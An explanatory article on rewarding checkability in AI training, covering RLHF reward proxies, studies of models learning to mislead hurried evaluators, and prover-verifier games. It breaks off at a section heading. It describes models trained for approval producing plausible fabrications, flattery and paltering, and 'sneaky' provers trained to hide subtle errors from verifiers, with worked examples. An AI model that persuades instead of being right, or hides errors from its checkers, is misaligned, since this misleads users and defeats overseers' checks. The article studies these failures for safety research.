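# Rewarding checkability instead of apparent support in AI training

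## What it means to reward checkability

In AI training, checkability is the degree to which a given verifier accepts a model's correct answers and rejects its wrong ones, even when the wrong ones are designed to convince. The verifier, which judges whether an answer is correct, can be a person, another model or a program, and is usually weaker than the model that produced the answer. Several research groups have proposed rewarding models for checkability because the more common practice rewards apparent support, which only resembles it.

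In the common practice, a rater judges a model's answers, and those judgements feed into training. The rater is a person or a model standing in for one. Raters tend to work quickly and often could not have answered the question themselves, but they can see whether an answer gives reasons, cites sources and is coherent. Apparent support means reasons and citations that make an answer look well founded, whether or not they would hold up if checked. A model can earn the same reward by giving apparent support for a wrong answer as by being right and explaining why.

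### How models learn from ratings

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, the developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, people supply preference data, for instance by reading two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that predicts how people would rate the answer. Third, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the language model the policy at this stage because it determines the probability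 of every possible answer. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and too expensive to score every answer during training. The reward model also adds a layer between the training signal and what the developer wants. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. The oracle reward measures what the developer wants, for example whether the answer is correct, and usually takes experts without a time limit to establish. Ratings from individual people in a hurry approximate the oracle reward, but these people take shortcuts and miss errors. The reward model approximates their ratings and inherits the same weaknesses.

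A proxy reward is an easily obtained score used for most of training, and the gold reward is the more trusted but harder to obtain score that it stands in for. Human ratings are therefore gold relative to the reward model but only a proxy relative to the truth. Lambert regards the reward signal in RLHF as a proxy at best, and thinks this makes RLHF prone to over-optimization, where past some point training keeps raising the policy's proxy score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

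RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but only for tasks where a program can check the final answer. The reward depends on whether that answer matches the known correct one, so this method doesn't need a human rater, but it also doesn't reward the explanation that comes with the answer.

Several experiments on checkability depend on a particular way of turning rewards into updates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt and the algorithm scores each one against the rest of its group:

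advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose the policy generates four answers, and one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. *RePO* (2025) notes this limitation for tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

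This matters for any scheme built on fines or charges. A charge that falls equally on every answer in the group drops out of the formula, and so does a doubling of all the rewards at once. A penalty changes the policy only if some answers in the group incur it and others escape it. (Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division by the standard deviation; there the absolute size of a penalty counts again.)

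### Approval, correctness and checkability

When a model answers a question and gives an argument for its answer, an approval reward depends on whether the rater accepts the answer. A correctness reward depends on whether the answer matches the ground truth, regardless of the rater's judgment. A checkability reward depends on how well the rater's acceptance tracks the answer's correctness. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) divides this into completeness, which requires correct answers that the verifier accepts, and soundness, which requires the verifier to reject wrong answers even from a model that is trying to fool it.

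A made-up example shows how much the three rewards can differ. Suppose a model can write in a polished or a checkable style, and 60% of its answers are right in either style. Raters accept 95% of polished answers, whether they are right or wrong. They accept 80% of checkable answers that are right and 10% of those that are wrong.

| Per 100 answers, 60 of them right | Polished | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
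| Right answers that raters accept | 57 | 48 |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 38 | 4 |
| Approval (all acceptances) | 95 | 52 |
| Correctness | 60 | 60 |
| Gap between the acceptance rates | 0 | 0.7 |

Training on approval pushes the model towards polish, whatever its accuracy. If *p* is the share of right answers, raters accept checkable answers at a rate of 0.1 + 0.7*p*, which reaches only 80% even when every answer is right. Training on correctness favours neither style. Only training on the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers favours the checkable style.

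The larger the gap, the more a rater's verdict helps someone who relies on it. Accepted answers in the polished style are right 60% of the time, no more often than answers no rater has checked. Accepted answers in the checkable style are right 48 times out of 52, or about 92% of the time.

However, raters reject 12 right answers in the checkable style and only 3 in the polished one. With the checkable style, they accept nine fewer right answers and 34 fewer wrong ones. The polished style is therefore better if accepting a wrong answer does less than about a quarter (9/34) as much harm as accepting a right one does good. That may well be true for brainstorming, but it is hard to believe for medical advice.

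The gap is also an incomplete training target because it leaves out how often the model is right. A model could get nine questions in ten wrong and still score close to 1 if its errors were obvious. This is presumably why Kirchner and colleagues' completeness condition requires answers to be correct as well as accepted. Measuring the gap requires ground truth, at least for the training questions. The acceptance rate for wrong answers means little if those answers are careless, since a verifier who catches 90% of ordinary slips may miss most of the errors that optimization has made hard to spot.

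The gap is also hard to use directly in training because it is measured over a collection of answers, while reinforcement learning requires a reward for each one. One way to convert it is to give a reward of 1 when the rater's verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the average reward is (1 + gap) ÷ 2, so raising the average reward is equivalent to raising the gap. With any other mixture, the average reward gives more weight to whichever kind of answer is more common.

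### What training on approval did to evaluators

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of how approval training affects the people who judge the results. They trained models of about seven billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program. The training used stand-ins for human judgement, with two different reward models scoring the passage answers and the two simplest test cases scoring the programs. The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the passage answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

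After training, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs. On the passage questions, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general reward model and from 42.9% to 58.5% with a task-specific one. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs and by about 24 points for passages, to 70.2% with the general reward model. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the untrained models', so lack of effort does not explain the increase. The trained models' arguments were more consistent, with better-chosen quotations and more plausible fabrications, and their faulty programs passed the tests evaluators wrote.

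In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report repeating the training with the oracle reward, which gave credit only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. They then had people judge the outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the passage questions, the reward did not improve the explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure, which the study counted as not approving. On the programs, however, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Rewarding correctness alone can therefore leave people unable to recognise correct answers, though it does not always do so.

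Kirchner and colleagues found a stronger version of the same problem in school mathematics. When they trained a model only to reach the right final answer, its accuracy rose but its solutions became less legible. Legibility is how accurately and quickly people can judge whether a written solution is correct. The solutions grew longer and eventually close to unintelligible, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than before.

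The approval result is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll traced much of it to what they consider major bugs. The reward models for the passage task never received the passage, so they could not tell a true argument from a plausible one. The policy received shortened passages, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of these lacked the information needed to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer model that could fit it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original set-up.

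Their re-examination covered only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators, and they acknowledge both limits. When they restored the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. The choice of model or the prompts must therefore account for some of the difference. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators also lack the time to read everything.

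Both sides can be largely right. The experiment is weak evidence about how much a well-built RLHF pipeline misleads people, and its percentages should not be applied to one. It is better evidence about the narrower case where the model has little chance of finding the right answer and the reward model cannot check it, so the model can only learn to persuade. The cut passages may also have weakened the explanations in the oracle-reward runs, but Chandna and colleagues did not test this.

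Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and other evidence supports this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) discusses this episode alongside earlier findings that human preference judgements favour agreeable answers. Neither case shows how often approval training misleads people overall.

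### What a training scheme has to settle

A developer who wants to reward checkability must first decide who will check the answers. Whether an answer is checkable depends on the verifier, since a small model may be able to verify an answer that a person with 45 seconds can't, or the other way round. The choice of verifier also determines which errors can be penalized, because the verifier has to find them first.

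Checking every answer thoroughly is impractical when the checker is an expert or has to open every cited source. An audit, which is a deeper check on only some of the answers, takes less work but leaves most wrong answers unexamined, so the penalty for failing it has to be larger. If an audit covers one answer in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times what the model gains by cheating, or the model still gains by cheating on average. But if the penalty is too large, the model can avoid it by declining to answer.

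Rewarding checkability has drawbacks. It takes up the checker's time, and the model may give up some accuracy in order to be easy to check, which researchers call the legibility tax. The model may also stop doing useful work that no available checker can confirm.

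## Training a prover against a small verifier on school mathematics

A prover-verifier game trains two models against each other. The prover produces an answer with reasoning or evidence for it, and the weaker verifier learns to judge the answer. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) brought the game into machine learning with small networks and toy problems. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted it to language models that solve school mathematics problems, and tested whether people could check the solutions too.

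### The game before language models

The idea comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it can take an enormous search to find out whether some numbers in a long list add up to a given total, but anyone can check a proposed selection by adding it up. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a limited verifier that the answer to such a question is "yes". The proof system is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is "no".

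Anil and colleagues used neural networks for both the prover and the verifier. They rewarded the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that was correct. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and works against it when the correct answer is "no".

Whether this leads to honest proofs depends on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues analysed eight possible orders of play and looked for the equilibria of each, meaning the pairs of strategies from which neither side gains by departing. Most of the orders have a flaw:

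- If the verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy, it can simply give that problem's answer whatever the prover's message, so it never learns to check anything.
- If the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". When half the answers are "yes" and the messages are uninformative, that probability stays at 50% and the loss at about 0.69. Informative messages would bring the loss down to zero when the answer is "yes" but drive it up without limit when the answer is "no".
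- If both commit at once and see the problem afterwards, a complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a stalemate in which the verifier ignores every message and the prover has no incentive to send better ones.

The exception is the game in which the verifier commits to a rule first and the problem arrives afterwards. The verifier then needs a rule that works against the best response any prover can make. Anil and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of this game is complete and sound, provided that the verifier can choose a complete and sound rule. These are Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits knowing that a follower will respond as well as it can.

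In one of their experiments, the verifier had to decide whether a plus sign in a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue pixels had a particular colour. It could look at only part of the grid, but the prover's message could direct it to a spot. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus sign when the answer was "yes". When the answer was "no", it sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it.

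Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or searched directly for the messages most likely to win acceptance. The verifier still accepted every "yes" case. It rejected every "no" case from the retrained prover and 99% of those with directly optimized messages. For comparison, they trained another verifier with a prover that always argued for the right answer. That verifier rejected none of the "no" cases once the prover began arguing for "yes" regardless. (The column headings call these figures precision, but the captions also call them specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier rejects. They must be specificity, because a verifier that accepts every "yes" case can't have a precision of zero.)

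The two networks took turns learning in these experiments, which approximates simultaneous play, because computing the prover's best response at every step would have taken too long. Simultaneous play also allows the stalemate, so the theory could not guarantee a good result, and the evidence for one comes from the stress tests.

### Completeness and soundness for written solutions

A school mathematics problem has many possible answers, so the prover has no "yes" to argue for. Kirchner and colleagues instead had the verifier judge finished solutions. In their formal version, the verifier reads a problem *x* and a solution *z* and returns a score *v*(*x*, *z*) between 0 and 1, where 1 means full acceptance. One language model plays two prover roles, with a different prompt for each. The helpful prover, *h*, is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover,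 *s*, is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The sneaky prover is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, on the pretext that this will help a student.

Their definition of checkability has two parts:

- Completeness: for every problem *x*, the solution *h*(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem *x* and every prover *s* from the same model family as *h*, if *s*(*x*) is wrong, then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

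A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the known one, even if the reasoning is bad. Soundness is required only against adversaries from the prover's own model family, because Kirchner and colleagues want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training.

A neural network is unlikely to satisfy either condition perfectly, so the experiments use a looser standard. The helpful prover should usually be right, and the verifier should accept most of its correct solutions. The verifier should also rarely accept wrong solutions that an adversary finds with a limited amount of training. Soundness in this sense depends on how much effort has gone into breaking the verifier.

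### What the theorem proves

In the formal game, the verifier's reward falls with its classification errors, with helpful and sneaky solutions counting equally. The prover's reward, *r*(*v*, *q*), depends on the verifier's score *v* and on whether the solution fits the prover's role. If it does, *q* is 1, and otherwise *q* is 0. A right solution fits the helpful role and a wrong one fits the sneaky role. The reward must meet two conditions:

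1. *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for all scores *v*₁ and *v*₂. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that does not, however convincing either is.
2. *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂. Among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

By Theorem 1, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium that the verifier leads. To see why completeness and soundness imply an equilibrium, suppose that both hold. The helpful prover already gives correct solutions with the highest possible score, so it can't do better. The sneaky prover's wrong solutions all score zero, and the role condition means that it would earn even less by switching to correct ones. The verifier makes no mistakes, so it can't improve either.

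In the other direction, if checkability fails, the players are not in equilibrium, because one of the provers could raise its reward by changing its solution. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could raise its reward by getting it right. If some wrong solution had a score above zero, the sneaky prover could raise its reward by switching to that solution.

Language models do not meet the theorem's assumptions. The proof assumes the prover can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, but a language model samples its solutions at random and can represent only some of the possible mappings. Even if a suitable equilibrium exists, training is not guaranteed to find it, and Kirchner and colleagues settle for an approximate, local one.

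The proof also assumes that the verifier makes no errors at equilibrium. That follows only if a perfect verifier is among those available, which Anil and colleagues explicitly assume. This is a large assumption for a method meant to work with a weak verifier. The theorem is better understood as a reason to choose this game over the alternatives than as a guarantee about any trained model.

### One round of training

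Kirchner and colleagues used larger and smaller models from the GPT-4 family. They first fine-tuned these models lightly on mathematical text, including derivations that people had written. The problems came from a public set of grade-school word problems, which the researchers enlarged with synthetic ones from ChatGPT. They split the problems into two halves, one for each model, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. A round then goes as follows:

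1. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's problems from the initial prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. Each prover contributes as many right solutions as wrong ones. In the opening round, round 0, only the initial prover contributes.
2. They train a verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem. It learns to give the correct solution a higher score than the wrong one, and a small penalty keeps its scores centred on zero.
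3. They train a prover on the other half of the problems. For each problem, the prompt assigns the helpful or the sneaky role at random. The model writes a batch of solutions, a program checks their final answers, and the verifier scores them.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, updates the prover on these rewards, with the usual small penalty for drift.
5. In the main experiment, the round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's right ones. The new prover's solutions then join the next verifier's training data.

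Both models start each round from their initial weights, so only the growing collection of solutions carries over. Each new verifier trains on the tricks that fooled the previous one, labeled as wrong, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

Balancing right and wrong solutions keeps the verifier from gaining by accepting or rejecting everything. Including earlier rounds should also make it harder for old tricks to work again.

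### Three ways to reward the prover

The theory does not specify the exact reward, and Kirchner and colleagues tried three versions. They call the best one signed relative convincingness. It subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution that scores above the average receives this difference as its reward if it fits the role, and the negative of the difference if it does not. Every other solution receives −1, whether or not it fits.

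Under the correctness-gated reward, a solution that fits the prover's role receives the verifier's score, and any other solution receives −2. In the last version, every solution receives the verifier's score, regardless of correctness or role. Kirchner and colleagues call this iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people optimize for it.

The table applies the three rewards to an invented batch of four solutions from the helpful prover, with an average score of zero.

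| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed relative convincingness | Correctness-gated | Convincingness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.4 | −1 | −2 | −1.4 |

Under signed relative convincingness, the right but unconvincing solution earns less than the wrong but fairly convincing one. This violates the theorem's first condition, that any solution that fits the prover's role should earn more than any that does not. The correctness-gated reward satisfies both conditions, but it trained worse. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 and did not start rising until round 5. If the verifier had been learning steadily, that number should have risen steadily too.

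Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how quickly the two roles develop separate styles. With the correctness-gated reward, any wrong solution earns the sneaky prover more than any right one, so it quickly learns to give wrong solutions but takes longer to learn to make them convincing. If its solutions look different from the helpful prover's, the verifier can tell right from wrong by recognizing the style, without looking for the error. This training would not prepare the verifier for a wrong solution written in the helpful prover's style.

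To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to predict which role had produced a solution. With the correctness-gated reward, it could do so easily throughout training. With signed relative convincingness, it could also do so at the end of the first round, but its accuracy was close to chance by the last. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers also say they may not have tuned the correctness-gated version well or run it for enough rounds.

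The convincingness-only reward resembles ordinary RLHF with a reward model that the developer retrains after each failure. Kirchner and colleagues ran each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data. Accuracy generally took longer to fall that far in later rounds, so the verifier became more robust to provers trained with this reward. Its robustness to provers trained with the other two rewards improved only sometimes. In a small pilot study, people judged solutions from later rounds no more accurately than those from earlier ones.

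### Resistance to attack and the size of the verifier

With signed relative convincingness, the sneaky prover took longer to fool the verifier in later rounds. This could have been a side effect of the two roles sharing one set of weights, since training for one role may disturb the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers, used only in the sneaky role, against the verifiers from five rounds, using each of the three rewards. These provers also took longer to fool later verifiers.

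Larger verifiers resisted attacks better. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after round 0. When it had a thousandth, attacks with two of the three rewards kept succeeding until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are far from complete and that there is no simple way for them to rule out every sneaky prover in the model family.

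They also tested each verifier on pools with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, all written by the helpful prover from the same round. The solution that the verifier scored highest was correct more often in later rounds. Because the pools were balanced, the prover's growing accuracy can't explain the improvement.

Verifier size also affected the prover. Training went similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. One sample solution to a question about a man's age contained repeated promises to introduce useful concepts, switched to counting in dollars, and gave 385 instead of the correct answer, 45. Training with a verifier as large as the prover produced high accuracy but poor legibility, and the verifier did not become more robust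 over successive rounds.

The smallest verifiers may be too weak to follow a solution at all, so the prover learns whatever happens to raise its score. When the verifier is nearly the same as the prover, the sneaky prover may be able to predict its mistakes. But Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of training solutions only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, then used that mixture for the other sizes. They can't rule out that better settings would have made training work with the smallest and largest verifiers too. The ratio of one thousandth worked for one family of models on one task, and it may not carry over to others.

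### How the errors changed

As training went on, the sneaky prover's errors became harder to spot. Early wrong solutions often had several obvious mistakes or went off topic. One solution from round 1 discussed the meaning of "lemonade" before guessing an answer.

A solution from round 3 calculated how two flatmates should share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It added up the areas correctly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps followed correctly from that error, and each flatmate's share came out as $100 instead of $75.

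OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, includes a similar pair. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The sneaky solution from round 1 multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36 for the father's age instead of 45. The one from round 3 got 75 by making Shawna five times as old as Aliya, a mistake that a reader checking only the arithmetic would miss because the calculations were correct.

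Kirchner and colleagues measured the change by having GPT-4 rate small portions of each solution. The lowest rating within a wrong solution stayed very low, so GPT-4 could still find the flaw, but the average rating rose as the rest of the solution became sound. This probably helps explain why the verifiers improved, because when a wrong solution is nearly all correct, the error itself is almost the only sign that the solution is wrong.

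### What people could check

Kirchner and colleagues compared the helpful prover with their correctness-only model, whose solutions had become harder to judge as its accuracy rose. That model began to solve the same question in several ways, and its accuracy fell sharply at about 8,000 steps because its solutions had reached the maximum length. The paper presents the decline in people's judgements only in charts, but OpenAI reports that evaluators made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Their judgements worsened most on questions that the model could not answer reliably.

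The main human experiment used solutions from this model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps, from the initial model, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. The researchers recruited 75 contractors and gave each a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. They worked for at most four hours in total, to limit learning and fatigue, and were never told whether their verdicts were right. After the researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, 15,983 judgements remained.

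Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the initial model's, although it solved many more problems. According to OpenAI, its accuracy improved half as much as that of the model trained only for correctness, and the shortfall is the legibility tax in this experiment. Kirchner and colleagues think this figure may overstate the tax, because they trained the model's working itself to be legible when it could have solved the problem first and explained it afterwards.

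Two features of the test limit what its results mean. The researchers left out every problem for which a prover produced only right or only wrong solutions, which tended to remove the easiest and hardest problems. They also told contractors to judge the whole solution but defined correctness by the final answer. If they scored the verdicts by that definition, a contractor who rejected faulty reasoning behind a right answer would have been marked wrong, making solutions that people find confusing look even less legible than they are.

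### From a small model to people

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to small models seemed to transfer to people. This is the study's most important claim, because a small model can score millions of solutions during training, far more than people could. The helpful prover's results support the claim, since people found its later solutions easier to check than its earlier ones even though its reward used no human judgement.

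However, while accuracy rose, the solutions stayed only as legible as those of the initial model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. They may also have stayed legible partly because they were less accurate than solutions from correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training at a less accurate but more legible point, though they know of no principled way to choose one. The study does not compare the two methods at equal accuracy, which would show how much the verifier contributed.

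The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is much thinner. In the main experiment, the wrong solutions came from provers trained to give correct answers, so the mistakes contractors were looking for weren't deliberate. The claim that people also found sneaky solutions harder to judge as training went on comes from an earlier pilot with 10 contractors, who had a minute for each solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or carelessness could have lowered their accuracy even if the errors had stayed the same, and practice could have raised it. In an appendix, Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, but they state the result in their abstract without that warning.

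If the pilot result holds, errors that fool a small verifier also fool people, which makes the verifier a reasonable stand-in for them. But the researchers retrained the verifier on each new batch of deceptive solutions and did not retrain the contractors. Soundness towards the verifier could therefore improve while soundness towards people got worse, at least when the prover is trying to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to supply practice material for models that find flaws in other models' work.

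Success with a model verifier also didn't always carry over to people within the study. Convincingness-only training made verifiers more robust but didn't detectably improve human accuracy, and provers trained against a verifier of their own size were accurate but hard to read. The human data for both findings come from the same pilot, so they aren't conclusive, but they suggest that any transfer depends on the reward and on the verifier being much weaker than the prover.

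School mathematics is also a favourable place to look for transfer. The problems are easy, their solutions follow standard patterns, and every one has a known answer. Most adults could work through them with enough time, so the contractors were weak verifiers because of the 45-second limit. A person who has to judge research mathematics or a large program may lack the knowledge as well as the time, and a small language model may be a poor predictor of what that person would miss. Kirchner and colleagues tested only one dataset and did not examine whether training on problems with known answers makes a model more legible elsewhere. Their method also requires a written justification, which not every task allows.

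### Extensions since 2024

The verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' study reads one solution and can't ask about it, though the researchers expect that several rounds of interaction would make training much more efficient. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024; presented at ICLR in April 2025) provides a common framework for protocols in which a verifier interacts with one or more provers. Hammond and Adam-Day also added several new protocols and tested the approach on a toy problem about graphs and on a task in which language models check code. Their work takes the game beyond school mathematics, but it examines what a model verifier can learn and leaves open whether people would benefit.

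*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates finding an answer from making it checkable. It also offers another possible reason why Kirchner and colleagues lost accuracy: the prover in the ordinary game has no room to reason before it starts writing its proof. If so, some of the loss came from how they set up the prover rather than from a conflict between being right and being easy to check. The study leaves human evaluation to future work, so it can't confirm the transfer to people either.

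## Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues' prover had to find the right answer and make it easy to check in the same piece of writing. According to Yegon Kim and Juho Lee in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, this lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, from the 80% achieved by training for correctness alone to 60%. They try to avoid this loss by using two models. A solver learns to get answers right, and a translator then rewrites each solution for the verifier.

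### Where the term comes from

The legibility tax is a kind of alignment tax, a term for anything lost or spent in aligning an AI system. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) separates lost performance, development costs and delays in deployment. The phrase "legibility tax" does not appear in the post, but Kirchner and colleagues, including Leike, cited it when they used the phrase for the accuracy their prover lost. That loss is a performance tax in Leike's sense.

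Leike suggests measuring a performance tax in inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the original model, the tax is 100%. He thinks even 10% might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, which don't compete for customers.

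Kirchner and colleagues had already suggested having a second model write the explanation, partly for accuracy and partly because they worried that optimizing the reasoning itself might encourage a model to hide its intentions.

### The game with a translator

Kim and Lee train the solver first and then leave it unchanged. The translator receives a problem and the solver's solution, and writes a new solution for the verifier to score between 0 and 1. The translator has to be faithful, meaning that it must keep the solver's final answer, so accuracy depends entirely on the solver. The game still requires soundness and completeness, but completeness now means only that the verifier fully accepts every translation with a right answer. The original definition also required a right answer to every problem, which Kim and Lee consider unnatural because a model can get some problems wrong and still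 give checkable proofs for the others.

As in the ordinary game, one model plays two roles. The faithful translator argues for the solver's answer, and the sneaky translator argues for a wrong one. The sneaky translator is given the correct answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

The theorem uses the same two reward conditions as before, except that a translation now fits the faithful role if it keeps the solver's answer, right or wrong. Kim and Lee prove that the players are in a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier if and only if the game is complete and sound and the translator is faithful. The proof is much the same as for the ordinary game. It adds one step, which shows that if the faithful translator had changed the solver's answer, it could earn more by changing it back. The proof again assumes that a perfect verifier is available.

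A drawback of this design is that the faithful translator has to defend a wrong answer whenever the solver is wrong. In the formal game, it gets more reward the more convincing its defense is, so the only protection is the verifier's soundness.

### The reward used in training

The reward in the experiments differs from the one in the theorem. For each solution and role, the translator writes four versions, and the verifier scores them. Kim and Lee normalize the scores within each group of four, much as GRPO normalizes rewards. A version receives −2 if it does not fit its role or if it scores no higher than the group's average. Any other version receives its normalized score, with the sign reversed if the faithful translator is defending a wrong answer from the solver.

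The table shows what the faithful translator would earn for an invented group of four.

| Translation | Normalized score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer, very convincing | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Keeps the answer, fairly convincing | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Changes the answer | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps the answer, unconvincing | −1.6 | −2 | −2 |

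The reversed sign is presumably meant to discourage persuasive arguments for wrong answers, but it does so only weakly. In a group of four, a normalized score can't exceed about 1.7, so a convincing defence of a wrong answer always gets a higher reward than an unconvincing one. Because the training algorithm compares each version with the other three, in this example it would make both convincing defences of the wrong answer more likely, with the larger increase for the fairly convincing one.

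### What the experiment measured

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat (7 billion parameters) for the solver and the translator, and Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion) for the verifier. They saw little improvement in legibility in a preliminary run with a verifier a third of that size. They used 16,000 problems from an enlarged set of grade-school word problems, half for the verifier and half for the other two models. They ran eight rounds of training and gave more weight to recent rounds in the verifier's data.

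They then tested accuracy on 1,024 new problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver after training | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, changing about two answers. The prompt makes this easier by giving the translator the solver's final answer and telling it to end with that answer. Still, the result shows that training the translator to be convincing did not lead it to abandon the answers it was given. But the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, so the translator also wrote explanations for hundreds of wrong answers.

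There is much less evidence that the translations became more checkable. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee do not report how often the final verifier accepted correct translations and rejected wrong ones, and no humans judged the solutions. They say only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

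Their own example shows why that isn't enough. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out that 126 books were borrowed today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition of 42 and 126. The sneaky translator goes through the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. The two solutions differ mainly in the final number, and neither includes the addition that would show which is right. Most readers can do that sum themselves, but in a harder problem they might need the missing step.

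### Whether two models are necessary

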